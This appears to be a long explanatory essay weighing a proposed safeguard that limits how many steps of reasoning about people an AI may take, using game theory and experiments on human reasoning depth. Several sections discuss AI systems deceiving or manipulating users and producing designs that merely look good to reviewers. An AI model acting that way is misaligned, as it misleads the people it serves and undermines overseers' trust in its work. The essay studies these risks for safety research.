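# Capping how deeply an AI models people, as a defence against manipulation

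## What it means to reason about another mind to a given depth

Depth of reasoning is the number of steps a person or machine takes to work out what someone else will do. A driver who predicts that an oncoming car will keep to its lane takes one step, while a driver who considers what the other driver expects of them takes two. There is no logical limit to the number of steps, but most people in experiments stop after one to three. This reasoning relies on what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to represent what others believe, want and intend.

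The number of reasoning steps matters for AI safety because, in formal models, an agent that reasons further than its partner can deceive that partner. One possible safeguard is a depth cap, a limit on how many steps an AI system may reason about people. The cap can be absolute, meaning a fixed number, or relative, meaning it changes with how deeply the person the system is dealing with reasons. We can't judge whether either kind would protect people from manipulation without knowing what counts as a step, and different fields count steps differently.

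### The guessing game

In economics, the idea goes back to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared the stock market to a newspaper competition. Readers picked the prettiest faces from a hundred photographs, and the prize went to whoever came closest to the average preference. A shrewd reader therefore chose the faces they expected others to like. At the next stage, readers are "anticipating what average opinion expects the average opinion to be", as Keynes put it in a passage quoted in *A Cognitive Hierarchy Model of Games* (Camerer, Ho and Chong, 2004).

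Nagel (1995), in *Unraveling in Guessing Games*, turned the idea into an experiment with numbers. Each of 15 to 18 people in a room writes down a number from 0 to 100, and the winner is whoever comes closest to some fraction of the average, such as two thirds. Because of the fraction, each further step of reasoning leads to a different number, so the steps can be told apart. In Keynes's version the target is the average itself, so every step leads to the same number.

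A player who gives the others no thought might guess any number, and the average of many such guesses is 50. A player who expects the others to guess this way should guess two thirds of 50, which is 33.3. (The exact answer is slightly lower, about 32.6 in a group of sixteen, because a player's own guess pulls the average down, but Nagel saw no sign that anybody makes this correction.) A player who expects the others to guess 33.3 should guess 22.2, and one who expects them to guess 22.2 should guess 14.8.

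Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player does not reason about others, and a level-k player best-responds to the belief that the others are level k−1. A best response is the action that pays most given a belief about what others will do. Zhang and Sarkar (2026), in *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs*, write it in one line:

a(k) = BR(a(k−1))

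Here a(k) is the action of a level-k player and BR is the best response. In the guessing game, the formula gives a guess of 50 × (2/3)^k, which shrinks towards 0 as k grows. Everyone guessing 0 is an equilibrium, meaning that no player can do better by changing only their own guess. It is the only one because if the highest guess is above 0, two thirds of the average must lie below it, and whoever made that guess would have had a better chance with a lower one.

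Yet 0 is a bad guess in most groups. If everyone else is a level-1 player and writes 33.3, the target is about 22.2, so a player who stops at two steps of reasoning beats one who takes ten steps and writes 0.9. Reasoning one step further than the others helps, but going beyond that can make a player lose.

All of these numbers depend on the 50, the level-0 anchor, which is the assumed behaviour of a player who does not reason about others. Crawford (2008), in *Minicourse on “Level-k Thinking”*, calls the choice of anchor "the main issue" in defining a level-k model, even though estimates usually find very few level-0 players. The anchor matters mostly as a belief that level-1 players hold about how others will play.

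The number of steps attributed to a player depends on the assumed starting point. In the version of the game with one half instead of two thirds, a guess of 25 is one step down from 50 but two steps down from 100, where a player might start by reasoning that the average cannot be higher than that. Nagel tested both starting points and ran the game with other fractions, which helped to tell them apart. With a fraction of four thirds, every step from 100 stays at 100, so a starting point of 100 cannot explain the separate clusters of guesses that appeared. These results give decent support to 50 as the starting point for this game.

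Even with the anchor settled, one choice may fit several depths. Crawford applies the scheme to a chase in M. M. Kaye's novel *The Far Pavilions*. The hero, Ash, can flee south into warm country or north into the Himalayas in winter. Both Ash and his pursuers would rather go south, and the anchor is a coin toss. At level 1, Ash and the pursuers both go south for the warmth. A level-2 Ash foresees this and goes north. A level-3 Ash also goes north, but a level-4 Ash goes south. In the book Ash rides north and escapes, and a reader who knew only his direction could not tell whether he had reasoned two steps or three.

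### Expecting a mixture of people

Level-k players are strangely sure of themselves. A level-3 player believes that everybody else in the room is level 2, without exception. Camerer and colleagues replaced this with a cognitive hierarchy, in which each player believes the others are spread over all the lower levels. The share of players at level k follows a Poisson distribution:

f(k) = e^(−τ) × τ^k / k!

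The single parameter τ (tau) is the average number of steps. This distribution was chosen because each additional step puts more load on working memory, so the ratio of people who do k steps to people who do k − 1 should fall as k rises. If that ratio is proportional to 1/k, the distribution is Poisson. Camerer and colleagues suggest 1.5 as a reasonable value of τ for many games, which puts about 22 per cent of players at level 0, 33 per cent at level 1 and 25 per cent at level 2.

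Players in this model are also overconfident. They do not realise that anyone else thinks as far as they do, so they cut the distribution off just below their own level and rescale what is left. A level-k player's belief about the share of level-h players is

g(h) = f(h) / (f(0) + f(1) + … + f(k−1))

A level-2 player considers only levels 0 and 1, with weights of 0.4 and 0.6. The player expects an average guess of 0.4 × 50 + 0.6 × 33.3 = 40 and so guesses 26.7, compared with 22.2 under plain level-k.

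The gap widens quickly after that. A level-3 player guesses 23.9 in the cognitive hierarchy and 14.8 in plain level-k, and a level-4 player guesses 22.8 and 9.9. Further steps never bring the cognitive hierarchy guess below about 22.3, because high-level players have nearly the same beliefs and so make nearly the same choices. This affects where one would set a cap. If the cognitive hierarchy is the better description, limiting an agent to three steps instead of six barely changes its guess in this game, whereas under plain level-k the guess at six steps is less than a third of the guess at three. In 2008, Crawford considered the choice between the two descriptions still open.

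### Beliefs about beliefs, over time

In the guessing game, each player makes one move and sees nothing beforehand. Most dealings between people take longer, and each side learns about the other as they go. Computer scientists model such dealings with the interactive POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process). In an ordinary POMDP, an agent cannot see the state of the world directly, so it assigns a probability to each possible state, updates the probabilities after every observation, and picks the action with the best expected result over time. In an interactive POMDP, the agent also has beliefs about the other agent's beliefs, nested to a finite depth.

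*A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2005) uses a game show to explain the step from one agent to two. One door hides a prize worth 10, and the other hides a tiger. A player who opens the tiger's door loses 100. Listening for a growl loses 1 and identifies the correct side 85 per cent of the time. After one growl from the left, opening the right-hand door has an 85 per cent chance of gaining 10 and a 15 per cent chance of losing 100, for an expected value of −6.5. A second growl from the left raises the probability that the tiger is there to 97 per cent, which makes the right-hand door worth opening.

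Add a second contestant. Whenever either of them opens a door, the tiger's position becomes random again, and any growls heard before that are worthless. A contestant can listen for the creak of the other's door, though that signal is imperfect too. The contestant can also reason that if two growls have come from the left, the other has probably heard the same and is about to open the right-hand door. To make that prediction one needs a belief about what the other believes. In symbols:

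bᵢ ∈ Δ(S × Mⱼ)

Agent i's belief, b, is a probability distribution (Δ) over pairs of a state of the physical world (S) and a model of agent j (M). The model of j can include j's beliefs about i, so beliefs can be nested inside one another. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop the nesting at a chosen depth, where the innermost agent treats the other as noise in the environment. The computation still grows quickly with depth. With ten candidate models at each level, three levels of nesting require solving roughly a thousand planning problems.

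The framework also rules out mind control. An agent can change another's beliefs only by changing something the other observes, whether the resulting evidence is genuine or staged.

### One scale for several ways of counting

Later work on interactive POMDPs starts its numbering at −1. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2026), in *ℵ-IPOMDP*, call the number depth of mentalising, or DoM. An agent at DoM(−1) treats other people's actions as features of the environment, an agent at DoM(0) models the other as DoM(−1), and so on up. Psychologists often speak instead of orders of theory of mind and count only beliefs about beliefs, so that a first-order thinker is someone with a view about what another person believes. The three scales line up roughly like this:

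| Depth (level-k) | DoM | Order of theory of mind | What the agent works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | none | Nothing about the other as a reasoner |
| 1 | 0 | zero | What the other will do |
| 2 | 1 | first | What the other expects me to do |
| 3 | 2 | second | What the other thinks I expect of them |

"Depth" on its own means the number in the left-hand column. Terms from work outside these three conventions have to be converted case by case. Keynes used "third degree" for anticipating what average opinion expects, which is depth 2. *Interactive cognitive maps support flexible behavior under threat*, which models people as prey avoiding a predator, uses "1st-order" for prey that predict the predator's moves but not its expectations, which is depth 1. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assign 0 to an agent that plans its best reply to noise, though a level-k theorist with a random anchor would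 call the same agent level 1.

Arithmetic can correct these mismatches, but not a difference in anchors, the strategies placed at level 0. *Opponent-Model Search in Games with Incomplete Information* (Li, Zanuttini and Ventos, 2024) lets the modeller put any strategy at level 0. For a hand of bridge, it uses cautious strategies that secure the best result in the worst case, so the level-0 player is already respectable. The paper reconstructs a deal from a real tournament in which one player reasoned two steps up from that anchor and lost to an opponent who reasoned three. A cap of two steps allows very different reasoning when level 0 is competent bridge than when it is random play. A depth cap that gives a number without specifying the anchor therefore doesn't determine how clever the capped system may be.

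### Detail and foresight

A cap on depth does not limit how detailed an agent's model of a person can be. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi allow crude models, such as one in which the other agent picks every action with equal probability, and rich ones with beliefs, preferences and rational choice. A shopkeeper with ten years of a customer's receipts may predict to the penny the price at which that customer gives in, but is still at depth 1 if they never consider what the customer thinks the shop intends. A market trader who has known the customer for half a minute and wonders whether the customer suspects a markup is at depth 2, even though the trader's model has hardly any detail.

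Capping the depth of reasoning about other minds also does not limit how far ahead the agent plans. Hula, Montague and Dayan (2015), in *Monte Carlo Planning Method Estimates Planning Horizons during Interactive Social Exchange*, studied a ten-round trust game in which an investor decides each round how much money to send to a partner, who then decides how much to return. Their model has one number for the player's level of theory of mind and another for the planning horizon, the number of future rounds the player takes into account. Earlier studies with the same framework could look only two rounds ahead because the computation was so heavy. *Early childhood investment impacts social decision-making four decades later* applies this kind of model to adults who had taken part in a childhood programme, and reports that they planned further into the future. An opponent model can also include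 foresight without any nesting. Li and colleagues mention older game-playing programs that describe an opponent by how many moves ahead it searches and how it scores positions.

A swindler who spends a year being reliable before asking for a large loan needs patience and a good knowledge of the victim, but perhaps not much nested reasoning about beliefs. A regulator who capped an AI system at depth 1 would not limit its patience or its knowledge of the person it was dealing with.

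### Deception, manipulation and honest persuasion

Deception is deliberately causing a false belief in someone in order to gain from it. Alon and colleagues start from nearly the same definition but add that the deceiver must reason more deeply than the target.

A deceiver can create the false belief with an accurate signal. *Master Class on Structural Nonequilibrium Models of Strategic Thinking* (Crawford, 2009) retells an episode from the Chinese historical novel *Three Kingdoms*. General Kongming waits in ambush along the Huarong Road and lights campfires that accurately show where he is. The fleeing general Cao Cao sees the fires, takes them for a bluff meant to drive him onto the other road, and rides into the ambush.

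Manipulation is changing someone's behaviour by unfair means for one's own ends, and deception is one kind of it. Wearing down an exhausted person until they sign something and playing on a gambler's compulsion are other kinds, and neither has to involve a false belief. Game theory has no test for what counts as unfair, so people have to decide that on other grounds.

Honest persuasion changes what someone believes or does by giving them reasons and evidence that the persuader believes are true, and leaves them free to weigh these and say no. It can require as much depth as manipulation. A doctor trying to persuade a patient who is wary of a vaccine has to find out what the patient believes, and may have to consider what the patient thinks the doctor stands to gain. Alon and colleagues observe that when two agents share a goal, the same calculation that lets one shape the other's beliefs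 usually serves to pass on information. Counting the steps in an agent's reasoning therefore cannot by itself distinguish honest persuasion from manipulation.

Haggling is a borderline case of deception. In one simulation by Alon and colleagues, a sender offers a receiver a share of a sum of money in each of twelve rounds, and if the receiver refuses, both get nothing for that round. Some senders open with offers near zero and raise them after a refusal. A receiver at depth 1 recognises this pattern and turns down early offers, although a small share would be better than none, until the sender will go no higher. Alon and colleagues class this as deceptive because the receiver plants a false belief and profits from it.

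Shoppers do much the same at market stalls, and few people would call it unfair. An experienced stallholder knows that a first "no" is often just a move in the bargaining and draws no false conclusion from it. The simulated sender cannot make that allowance, because its "belief" is only two numbers, the lowest and highest offers still worth trying, and each refusal raises the lower one. By the definition, the same refusal deceives the simulated sender but not the stallholder, so one cannot classify a bargaining tactic without knowing what the other side expects.

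## The case for a cap, premise by premise

The idea of protecting people from an AI by limiting what it understands about them is older than today's chatbots. The first versions restricted how well a system could model minds at all, rather than counting its reasoning steps. Much of the case for and against a depth cap comes from the arguments over those early versions.

### An AI that does not understand people

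Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the dangers of advanced AI, described such a system in *Behaviorist genie*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital. A genie here is an AI that carries out limited tasks its user sets. A behaviourist genie can model minds only with an approved class of models, and in no more detail than those models allow. The name alludes to B. F. Skinner's school of psychology and to a time when scientists lost prestige by talking about what went on inside people's heads.

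Yudkowsky thought the restriction might ease several problems at once. An AI with a poor understanding of its programmers would have trouble deceiving or manipulating them. It would be less likely to simulate a person in such detail that the simulation was conscious, and then perhaps mistreat it. It would also have more difficulty improving its own design, and it would not reason about hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. It could still be extremely good with physical objects and technology, which Yudkowsky considered enough for some very important achievements. But he also called the restriction very severe. An AI that knows little about minds is not much help in working out what people value.

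The requirements are demanding. Designers would need a class of human models that is clearly safe, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI is modelling a human. That includes modelling the many things humans partly cause, such as traffic and house prices. The programmers might need an exception, because the AI has to understand some of what they intend, though not well enough to manipulate them. If the AI can rewrite itself, the restriction must survive the rewriting. An alternative is a system that cannot improve itself and needs approval from human monitors before modelling each new subject. Yudkowsky notes that the monitors' job would be hard if the system tried to open a new area of human modelling every second.

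Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, objected in the comments on Arbital that the idea might matter one day but was not worth thinking about while more urgent work remained. He would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for the sake of safety. He thought they would do so only if every reasonable approach to controlling AI had failed and the world was very well coordinated, or was run by one well-coordinated group. He also doubted that the restriction would make the problem much easier, because he found it hard to imagine developers who had more or less solved the problem of control but whose AI became dangerous once it started thinking about people. He called such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause trouble one way or another.

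Part of this criticism does not apply to a depth cap, because a cap does not limit detail. A capped system could know far more about people than a behaviourist genie, and would lose less of its usefulness. Christiano's other doubt applies in full. If a system would manipulate its user as soon as it could take a third step, preventing that step hides the problem without solving it.

### When a good-looking answer is weak evidence

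Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant gave the idea a fuller defence in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Their main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The engineers are not completely sure that the AI is safe, so they run it on data from an imaginary city, and then from stranger ones. The designs look reasonable and come with arguments and measurements in their favour. Kumar and Garrabrant ask whether the engineers should then use the AI for the real city.

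Kumar and Garrabrant think that whether a design that looks good is in fact good depends heavily on whether the AI has a model of people. If it has none, the design probably is good, because the AI had no way to aim for looking good. If it has one, the design may look good partly because of what the AI has learned about the people who will judge it. They compare this to an exam, where a good mark is decent evidence of knowledge if the student has studied the subject, but weaker evidence if the student has only practised on past papers.

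The effect could be large. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the designs an AI might produce are good, and reviewers approve 90 per cent of the good ones. If they also approve 10 per cent of the bad ones, an approved design has a 90 per cent chance of being good. If the AI can make bad designs so appealing that reviewers approve 90 per cent of those too, the chance falls to 50 per cent, the same as before the review.

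Keeping the AI ignorant of people does not fully remove this problem. When reviewers reject an odd design, the engineers will adjust the AI and try again, and after many rounds they may end up with an AI whose flaws the reviewers happen to miss. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not every time the system searches for an answer.

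Their argument about manipulation is that the first very capable AI may differ a little from its intended design, through a programming error or because its designers were confused. They want every design near the intended one to be safe too, but they write that human modelling is "very close to human manipulation in design space". Knowledge that helps a system predict what people want also helps it predict which loopholes they will overlook, so a small fault could turn a system meant to do what people want into one that manipulates them.

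Kumar and Garrabrant admit that avoiding human models is difficult. It isn't obvious how to use a system without them to bring about a future that people want, since a machine that proves theorems doesn't do that by itself. Even tasks that seem unrelated to people carry information about them. A transit system exists to move passengers, and a puzzle reveals something about whoever set it. People who try to write down exactly what they want usually leave things out, and it is hard to see how a machine could fill the gaps without a model of the person. For some tasks, copying aspects of human thought may also be the best way to perform well.

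One of their conclusions is that designers should model people very well to the extent that doing so is a good idea, and not at all to the extent that it is a bad one. A cap at two or three steps does neither. It would not help with the transit review, because predicting what reviewers will approve takes only one step. A cap might offer some protection against manipulation, provided that manipulation takes more steps than the cap allows.

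### Oversight as a lesson about people

Garrabrant returned to the subject in 2021, in a conversation with Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher. Shah accepted the approach's main attraction, which is that a system that has never learned much about humans seems less likely to trick them into, say, launching nuclear weapons. But he objected that this ignorance rules out human oversight of how the system thinks. If people inspect a system's reasoning and correct what they find, the system is likely to learn about those people in order to satisfy them. Shah thought such oversight could plausibly make AI a good deal safer, so giving it up might make AI less safe overall.

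Garrabrant replied that manipulation and uncorrected bad habits of thought are two separate risks. He said both deserve some effort, and that far fewer people were working on avoiding human models. Shah thought it much less likely that any route to safe AI involves very little human modelling, and wanted a lot more work on oversight. But he favoured steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

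Developers have since taken the course Shah favoured, whatever their reasons. Kumar and Garrabrant had suggested that an AI trained in computer-generated virtual worlds would be less likely to develop models of people than one trained on human text and video. The leading language models learn from enormous amounts of text that people wrote, and then from people's ratings of their answers. Keeping such a model ignorant of people is no longer realistic, which is one reason to consider a narrower limit. But Shah's point applies to the narrower limit too, because overseers who penalise every sign of a third reasoning step also teach the system what they notice.

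### From ignorance to limited depth

Game theory suggests letting a system model people, but no more deeply than they model it. Alon and colleagues conclude that shallower agents are "doomed to be manipulated" by deeper ones, because the shallower agents have no hypothesis that fits what the deeper agent is doing. The researchers think it is not unlikely that language models with a strong theory of mind would manipulate users if doing so benefited the models. Their remedy, however, equips the shallower agent to notice behaviour that none of its own models predicts and then stop cooperating, and it leaves the deeper agent unchanged.

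Zhang and Sarkar, writing in August 2026, come closer to a cap. They consider it important to "identify and calibrate the strategic depth of LLMs" (large language models) so that the models do not exploit people, who can reason only to a limited depth. Their experiment addresses how to identify that depth, and they do not name a depth to calibrate to. Calibrating also need not mean limiting, since they want models to be able to infer how deeply a driver or a trader is reasoning and to respond as a person would.

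Other writers have noticed the same imbalance but proposed different responses. Street (2024), in *LLM Theory of Mind and Alignment*, warns that people may be unable to follow the reasoning of a model that nests more mental states than they can, and recommends research into how bad actors might use such a model. *LLMs achieve adult human performance on higher-order theory of mind tasks* (2024), a study that Street led, calls for "technical guardrails" that would reduce the risks without destroying the benefits. Nguyen (2025), in *A Survey of Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, lists candidate techniques, including making a model unlearn selected knowledge and altering its internal activity. The law professor Martin Skladany, in *Here's How To Stop AI From Manipulating Us*, instead wants lawmakers to ban behavioural economics and neuroscience from AI training sets. The ban would limit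 what a model knows about human weaknesses, but not how many steps it can reason.

Nobody seems to have published a proposal to limit an AI system to a stated number of steps. The argument for such a limit has to draw on several of these writers, none of whom has made the whole argument.

### The argument

It has five premises:

1. To manipulate a person, a system must reason more deeply than that person does.
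2. People reason to a low depth, and researchers know roughly what it is.
3. A system that reasons no more deeply than people do is still useful.
4. Researchers can measure how deeply a system reasons.
5. Developers can enforce a limit on that depth.

If all five premises are true, developers can stop an AI system from manipulating people by capping its modelling depth at theirs, and the drawbacks are acceptable.

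The safety of the scheme rests on the claim that manipulation requires greater depth. Alon and colleagues show that greater depth makes manipulation possible, but not that manipulation is impossible without it. Defining manipulation to require greater depth, as they do for deception, would make the claim true but wouldn't help a person who fell for a lie outside the definition. The claim also has to hold for manipulation that involves no false belief. If the claim is false, even a perfect cap leaves people exposed, and perhaps less wary than they were.

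The claim about people has to specify a depth, and estimates of that depth vary with how it is measured. Games suggest one to three steps, but Street cites evidence that most people can handle up to five nested mental states. "I think that you think I will go left" contains two nested states and corresponds to depth 2, so Street's limit is roughly depth 5. A system capped at depth 5 could still out-reason nearly everyone in a guessing game.

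Some evidence suggests that a cap would sacrifice little usefulness. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) reviews simulations of a negotiation game called Coloured Trails, where the benefits of nested reasoning drop off after three levels, whether an agent bargains with another program or with a human. Street, citing simulated negotiations by Harmen de Weerd and colleagues, reports that agents' scores kept rising up to five nested mental states. The two figures may differ partly because of how levels are counted. "Useful" is also hard to define in a negotiation. If an AI assistant wins a better price for its user, the money comes from the other party, so the same extra level of reasoning can look like good service to the user and exploitation to the other party.

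Measuring and enforcing depth would be easy in an interactive POMDP, because the programmer chooses the depth before the agent runs. A language model has no such setting. Researchers have to infer its depth from what it does and writes, and developers can change it only indirectly, such as by further training. Yudkowsky's requirement of recognising every occasion on which an AI models a human also applies to a cap. A cap that worked in games with obvious rules but not in a chat about a user's marriage would miss the most important cases.

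### One number for everybody, or one for each person

Under an absolute cap of 2, the system is one step deeper than a person at depth 1, level with a person at depth 2 and shallower than a person at depth 3. If people's depths follow the distribution that Camerer and colleagues suggest, more than half of people are at depth 0 or 1 and would still face a deeper system. A cap of 1 would reduce that share to about a fifth, or to almost nobody if Crawford is right that very few people are at depth 0. But a system at depth 1 cannot model what anyone expects of it.

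A relative cap avoids this arithmetic, but it requires an estimate of how deeply each user reasons. Agents in a cognitive hierarchy assume everyone else reasons less deeply than they do, so a system capped at its user's depth cannot represent that user correctly. The estimate would have to come from a test the user takes beforehand or from a second, deeper system that watches the conversation, and that second system would have the ability the cap is meant to withhold.

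It is also unclear whose depth should set the cap when several people are involved. Street imagines AI assistants that help co-writers settle disagreements over a document, or help someone negotiate a deal. If the cap matches the user's depth, the other party to the deal may face an opponent that reasons more deeply than they do. If it matches the depth of the shallowest person present, that person is safe from being out-reasoned, but everyone gets a less perceptive assistant. The same trade-off appears with a single user. With a child at depth 1, the system could not consider what the child thinks it is trying to do, so it could not anticipate that the child might misunderstand it.

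## How many steps people actually reason

Capping an AI at human depth requires an estimate of how many steps people reason. The usual estimate is one or two, based on about thirty years of experiments in which people, mostly students, play simple games for small sums of money. This estimate has described groups of players well, but it is a much poorer guide to any individual player.

### Counting steps from guesses

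In Nagel's guessing game, most first guesses fall between depth 0 and depth 3, with clear spikes at the numbers for depths 1 and 2. *Identifying Level-k Reasoning in Repeated Games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) cites a 1997 follow-up by John Duffy and Nagel in which 73 per cent of players were at those two depths and less than 5 per cent were at depth 3.

A single guess is weak evidence of how deeply someone reasons, since a person may write 22 because it is their birthday. In 2006 Miguel Costa-Gomes and Vincent Crawford had each person play 16 two-person guessing games. The two players have different ranges to guess from and different targets, and each earns more the closer they come to their own multiple of the partner's guess. Georganas, Healy and Weber reused several of these games in *On the Persistence of Strategic Sophistication* (2014). In one of them, a player guesses between 100 and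 500 and aims for 0.7 times the partner's guess, while the partner guesses between 300 and 900 and aims for 1.3 times the player's. A depth-1 player expects the middle of the partner's range, 600, and guesses 420. A depth-2 player expects the partner to guess 390, which is 1.3 times the middle of the player's own range, 300, and so guesses 273. At depth 3 the guess goes back up to 382, so a person who just likes low numbers would not look like a deep reasoner in game after game.

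About 49 per cent of the guesses in the 2006 experiment exactly matched one of the predicted numbers. *Measuring Higher-Order Rationality with Belief Control* (Chen, Fong and Lin, 2023) reports that 49 per cent of the players were classified at depth 1 and only 3 per cent at depth 3, while 16 per cent played the equilibrium.

Camerer and colleagues suggested an average of 1.5 steps, which fits with this. They found higher averages among Caltech undergraduates and game theorists, and in simpler games. But using one average for all games made their model only slightly less accurate, so a single number is good enough for predicting how a crowd will behave.

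### The 11–20 game

People may stop early in guessing games only because the arithmetic is fiddly and the starting point is debatable. *The 11–20 Money Request Game* (Arad and Rubinstein, 2012) introduces a game without these obstacles. Two players each ask for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20, and each receives what they ask for. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives 20 more. The natural starting point is 20, the most a player can get for certain. The best response to 20 is 19, the best response to 19 is 18, and so on.

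Arad and Rubinstein gave the basic game to 108 economics students in Tel Aviv who had not studied game theory, and two variants to other students from the same pool. These are the percentages who chose each number:

| Number chosen | 20 | 19 | 18 | 17 | 16 | 15 | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Depth, if reasoned from 20 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
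| Basic game (108 players) | 6 | 12 | 30 | 32 | 6 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| Variant: steps cost nothing extra (53) | 15 | 40 | 21 | 9 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Variant: 20 can win the bonus (72) | 13 | 47 | 22 | 10 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

In the basic game, 74 per cent of the students asked for 17, 18 or 19. The students then had to explain their choices in writing, and most of those who had picked these three numbers described reasoning in steps. Those who had picked lower numbers, on the right of the table, had mostly guessed, so most of these low choices don't reflect deeper reasoning. Only one student explained 16 as the result of four steps, and nobody explained a lower number as the result of five or more.

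Each further step in the basic game costs the player a guaranteed shekel, which might be why people stopped at three steps. In the first variant, a player who picks 20 gets 20 shekels, and a player who picks any other number gets 17, plus the bonus if that number is one below the other player's. The fourth step, from 17 to 16, then costs nothing, but hardly anyone took it.

The other variant also gives the bonus to a player who asks for 20 when the other player asks for 11. That almost never happens, yet the most popular choice moved from 17 to 19. Arad and Rubinstein think the players saw that 20 had become more attractive, expected others to choose it, and stopped one step below. The payoffs also favoured stopping earlier than in the basic game. Going by the percentages in the table, the most profitable request was 17 in the basic game, which would have earned 23 shekels on average, and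 18 in the variant, which would have earned about 27. So students from the same classes look like depth-3 players or depth-1 players depending on whether the rules include this extra bonus.

### Ring games

All these counts start from an assumed anchor. Kneeland (2015), in *Identifying Higher-Order Rationality*, used a method that doesn't need one. Four players form an imaginary ring, and each player's earnings depend on their own choice and the next player's, with player 4's depending on player 1's. But player 4 has one option that pays best whatever player 1 does.

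Anyone who can read the payoff table will pick that option in seat 4. In seat 3, a player has to realise that player 4 will pick it. In seat 2, a player has to realise that player 3 will realise this, and seat 1 takes one more step of reasoning. Each person plays every seat in two versions of the game that differ only in player 4's payoffs. A person in seat 2 who thinks as far as seat 4 will change their choice between versions, but one who doesn't sees the same game twice and has no reason to change. The experimenter can therefore tell them apart without assuming how a thoughtless player behaves.

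Kneeland found that 93 per cent of subjects were rational, meaning that they took the best option when it didn't depend on anyone else's choice. The choices of 71 per cent also showed a belief that others are rational, those of 44 per cent a belief that others believe this too, and those of 22 per cent at least one more layer. These four levels correspond roughly to depths 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding up the shares gives an average depth of at least 2.3, well above the 1.5 of Camerer and colleagues.

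Both figures could be right. Cerigioni, Germano and colleagues (2020), in *Higher Orders of Rationality and the Structure of Games*, warn that the order of rationality an experimenter finds may depend on the game. This is a problem for anyone who wants to turn such a figure into a rule for situations that are not games.

### The same people in different games

Georganas and colleagues tested whether people who reason deeply in one game also do so in another, as they should if depth is a stable trait. In their study, 116 students at Ohio State University played six of the two-person guessing games and four "undercutting" games, in which a player usually wins $10 from the other player by choosing the number just below that player's. The researchers then estimated one level for each student in each set of games.

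For 27.3 per cent of the students, the level of reasoning in the undercutting games matched the level in the guessing games, compared with 29.4 per cent expected if levels were assigned at random. Among all possible pairs of students, 22.7 per cent kept the same order in both sets of games, 25 per cent swapped places, and the rest tied in at least one set. A student who reasoned more deeply than another in the undercutting games was, if anything, slightly more likely to rank below that student in the guessing games than above.

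Players' levels were more consistent between similar games, at least among the undercutting games. From one undercutting game to another, levels matched 57.6 per cent of the time, against 26.3 per cent expected by chance. Between guessing games, they matched 34.7 per cent of the time, close to the 31.1 per cent expected by chance. In one guessing game 43 per cent of the students looked like level-0 players, and in another fewer than 1 per cent did. Tests of IQ and memory mostly did not help predict a player's level.

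Georganas and colleagues suspect that reasoning in steps is one of several ways people approach an unfamiliar game, and that only some games prompt it. Instructions may matter too. Costa-Gomes and Crawford gave their players longer instructions and tested them on best responses before they began, and the players' levels matched from game to game 41.9 per cent of the time. If training explains the difference, the more consistent results partly reflect teaching in this kind of reasoning, which people don't get before talking to a salesman or a chatbot.

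### Thinking harder when it pays

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, have a different explanation for why levels move around. In their model, people behave as if they weigh the value of each further step of reasoning against the mental effort it takes. If c(k) is the cost of the k-th step and v(k) is its value, a player stops at the first k for which

c(k) ≤ v(k) and c(k+1) > v(k+1)

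The value of another step of reasoning depends on the game's stakes, and the effort it takes depends on the person. The same person may therefore take more steps when the stakes are higher.

The model also distinguishes the depth a player can reach from the depth their play shows. A player who can manage four steps, but thinks the opponent will stop at one, does best to act like a depth-2 player. They will play at their own limit only against someone they consider more sophisticated than themselves. A depth-2 choice therefore shows only that the player can take at least two steps.

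Alaoui and Penta tested this on 120 students in Barcelona with a version of the 11–20 game. They grouped some students by field ("math and sciences" or "humanities") and others by test score, and told each student which group their opponent came from. Students chose lower numbers, which means more steps, against opponents they were likely to think more sophisticated and when the bonus was larger. Every student also played against a number that a member of the other group had chosen against a fellow member. The results suggest that students considered both how clever their opponents were and what those opponents expected.

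The normal bonus in this experiment was worth one euro, and people may well think harder when their savings are at stake. But someone chatting with an assistant they trust may not see the conversation as a contest, and so may see no reason to take even a second step of reasoning.

Chen and colleagues tried to find the limits of people's reasoning by fixing what they believed about their opponents. They told 293 students in Taiwan that the other players were computers, programmed to earn as much as possible and to expect the same of everyone else. Against such opponents, the students had no reason to think fewer steps ahead than they could. For comparison, they also played against choices that other students had made earlier. In guessing games, the share who reached the fourth order of reasoning, the highest measurable, rose from 16 per cent against people to 30 per cent against computers.

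So what looks like shallow thinking comes partly from a low opinion of other people's reasoning. But when Chen and colleagues took the lower of each student's results in ring games and guessing games, about 70 per cent of the students still fell short of the third order. That is good evidence of a real limit on ability, at least without training or practice. The results also suggest that people may reason more deeply about an AI system than about each other if they see it as a rational opponent. However, the computers in Taiwan came with a written description of their goals, and most chatbot users don't get that much information.

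Fixing beliefs made levels only slightly more consistent. Against computers, 38.2 per cent of the students showed the same level in both kinds of game, compared with 32.8 per cent expected by chance, a difference of borderline statistical significance. Against people, the share was practically the same as expected by chance.

Gill and Rosokha asked 394 students at Purdue University what they believed other people would do in repeated prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each student played 25 of these games and, before each one, picked one of ten complete strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last games, the students also said how they expected other people's choices to be spread over the ten.

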